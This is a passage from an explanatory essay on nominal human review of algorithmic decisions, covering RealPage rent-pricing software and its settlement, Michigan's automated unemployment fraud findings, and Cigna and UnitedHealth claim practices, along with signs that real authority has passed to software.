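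A landlord who then rejects the advice and stays at $1,500 can fill all 102 flats, but collects only $153,000. Each landlord does better by accepting, and a careful check of the accounts would confirm it. The 980 remaining households pay an extra $98,000 a month between them, and 20 households must move away. No landlord chose to raise rents across the town or could have done so alone.

The numbers are invented and don't show that RealPage's software had this effect, but they illustrate why a landlord's right to refuse the software's advice is poor protection for tenants. The software's objective is more revenue, which benefits the landlord who reviews the advice and harms the tenants, who never see it.

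The settlement RealPage and the Justice Department proposed in November 2025 mainly restricts the software's data and design. RealPage, which admitted no wrongdoing, agreed not to use competitors' private data when recommending a rent. It may train its models on such data only if the data is at least twelve months old, and the models may not estimate effects for any area smaller than a state. It must also remove or redesign features that limited price cuts or aligned competitors' prices, and accept a court-appointed monitor.

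### How to recognise nominal review

An inspector can often tell from working conditions, without having to judge any single case, whether real authority has passed to the software.

One test of who really decided is what happens when nobody acts. In Michigan, an unanswered questionnaire led to a finding of fraud. Where rent recommendations are accepted automatically, an unread recommendation sets the rent. The same would be true of a loan system that refused unread applications at midnight, even if the loan officer had an "override" button.

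The time spent on each decision is also easy to measure. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had rejected over 300,000 claims in two months after a computer flagged them. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, or about 100 hours in total. Cigna defended the process as a quick way to handle routine claims. Speed does matter less when the check is simple, but 1.2 seconds is too short to read a patient's file.

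Targets can remove a reviewer's discretion without changing anyone's formal powers. Also in 2023, the medical news site STAT reported that a UnitedHealth subsidiary wanted staff to keep patients' stays in rehabilitation within 1% of the length an algorithm had predicted. For a predicted stay of 20 days, that is a margin of about five hours. UnitedHealth said the tool was only a guide.

Penalties for overriding are often milder than a reprimand. For example, someone may have to write an explanation to override but only click once to agree. Written reasons are still useful because they can reveal patterns, as with the solvent photographers. A bank could keep this benefit by asking for reasons in a random sample of both approvals and overrides.

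The reviewer may also lack the information needed to disagree. Banks that used SCHUFA's scores generally couldn't see what the scores were based on. Michigan's staff often had only quarterly wage figures. The agency found it hard to get weekly figures from employers, so more time would not have helped the staff much.

Even so, Michigan's records contain good evidence that a working right of review can change the result for some people. Only 8% of appealed fraud findings stood, according to a state audit cited in Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). People with strong cases were probably more likely to appeal, but appellants often won because a hearing brought out facts the agency had never seen.

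Appeals settled 4,955 of the fraud cases, while 62,784 went unappealed, so only about 7% had the protection of an appeal. The auditor found that the agency had not properly notified people of the accusations, and many missed the deadline to appeal as a result.

The later review shows that staff attention can fix mistakes caused by missing information. Among cases with staff involvement, 15% of reversals, covering about 1,000 people, came after the agency reached the claimant and learned something new. Nearly five times as many reversals came from wage averaging, which the agency stopped using after the US Department of Labor disallowed it.
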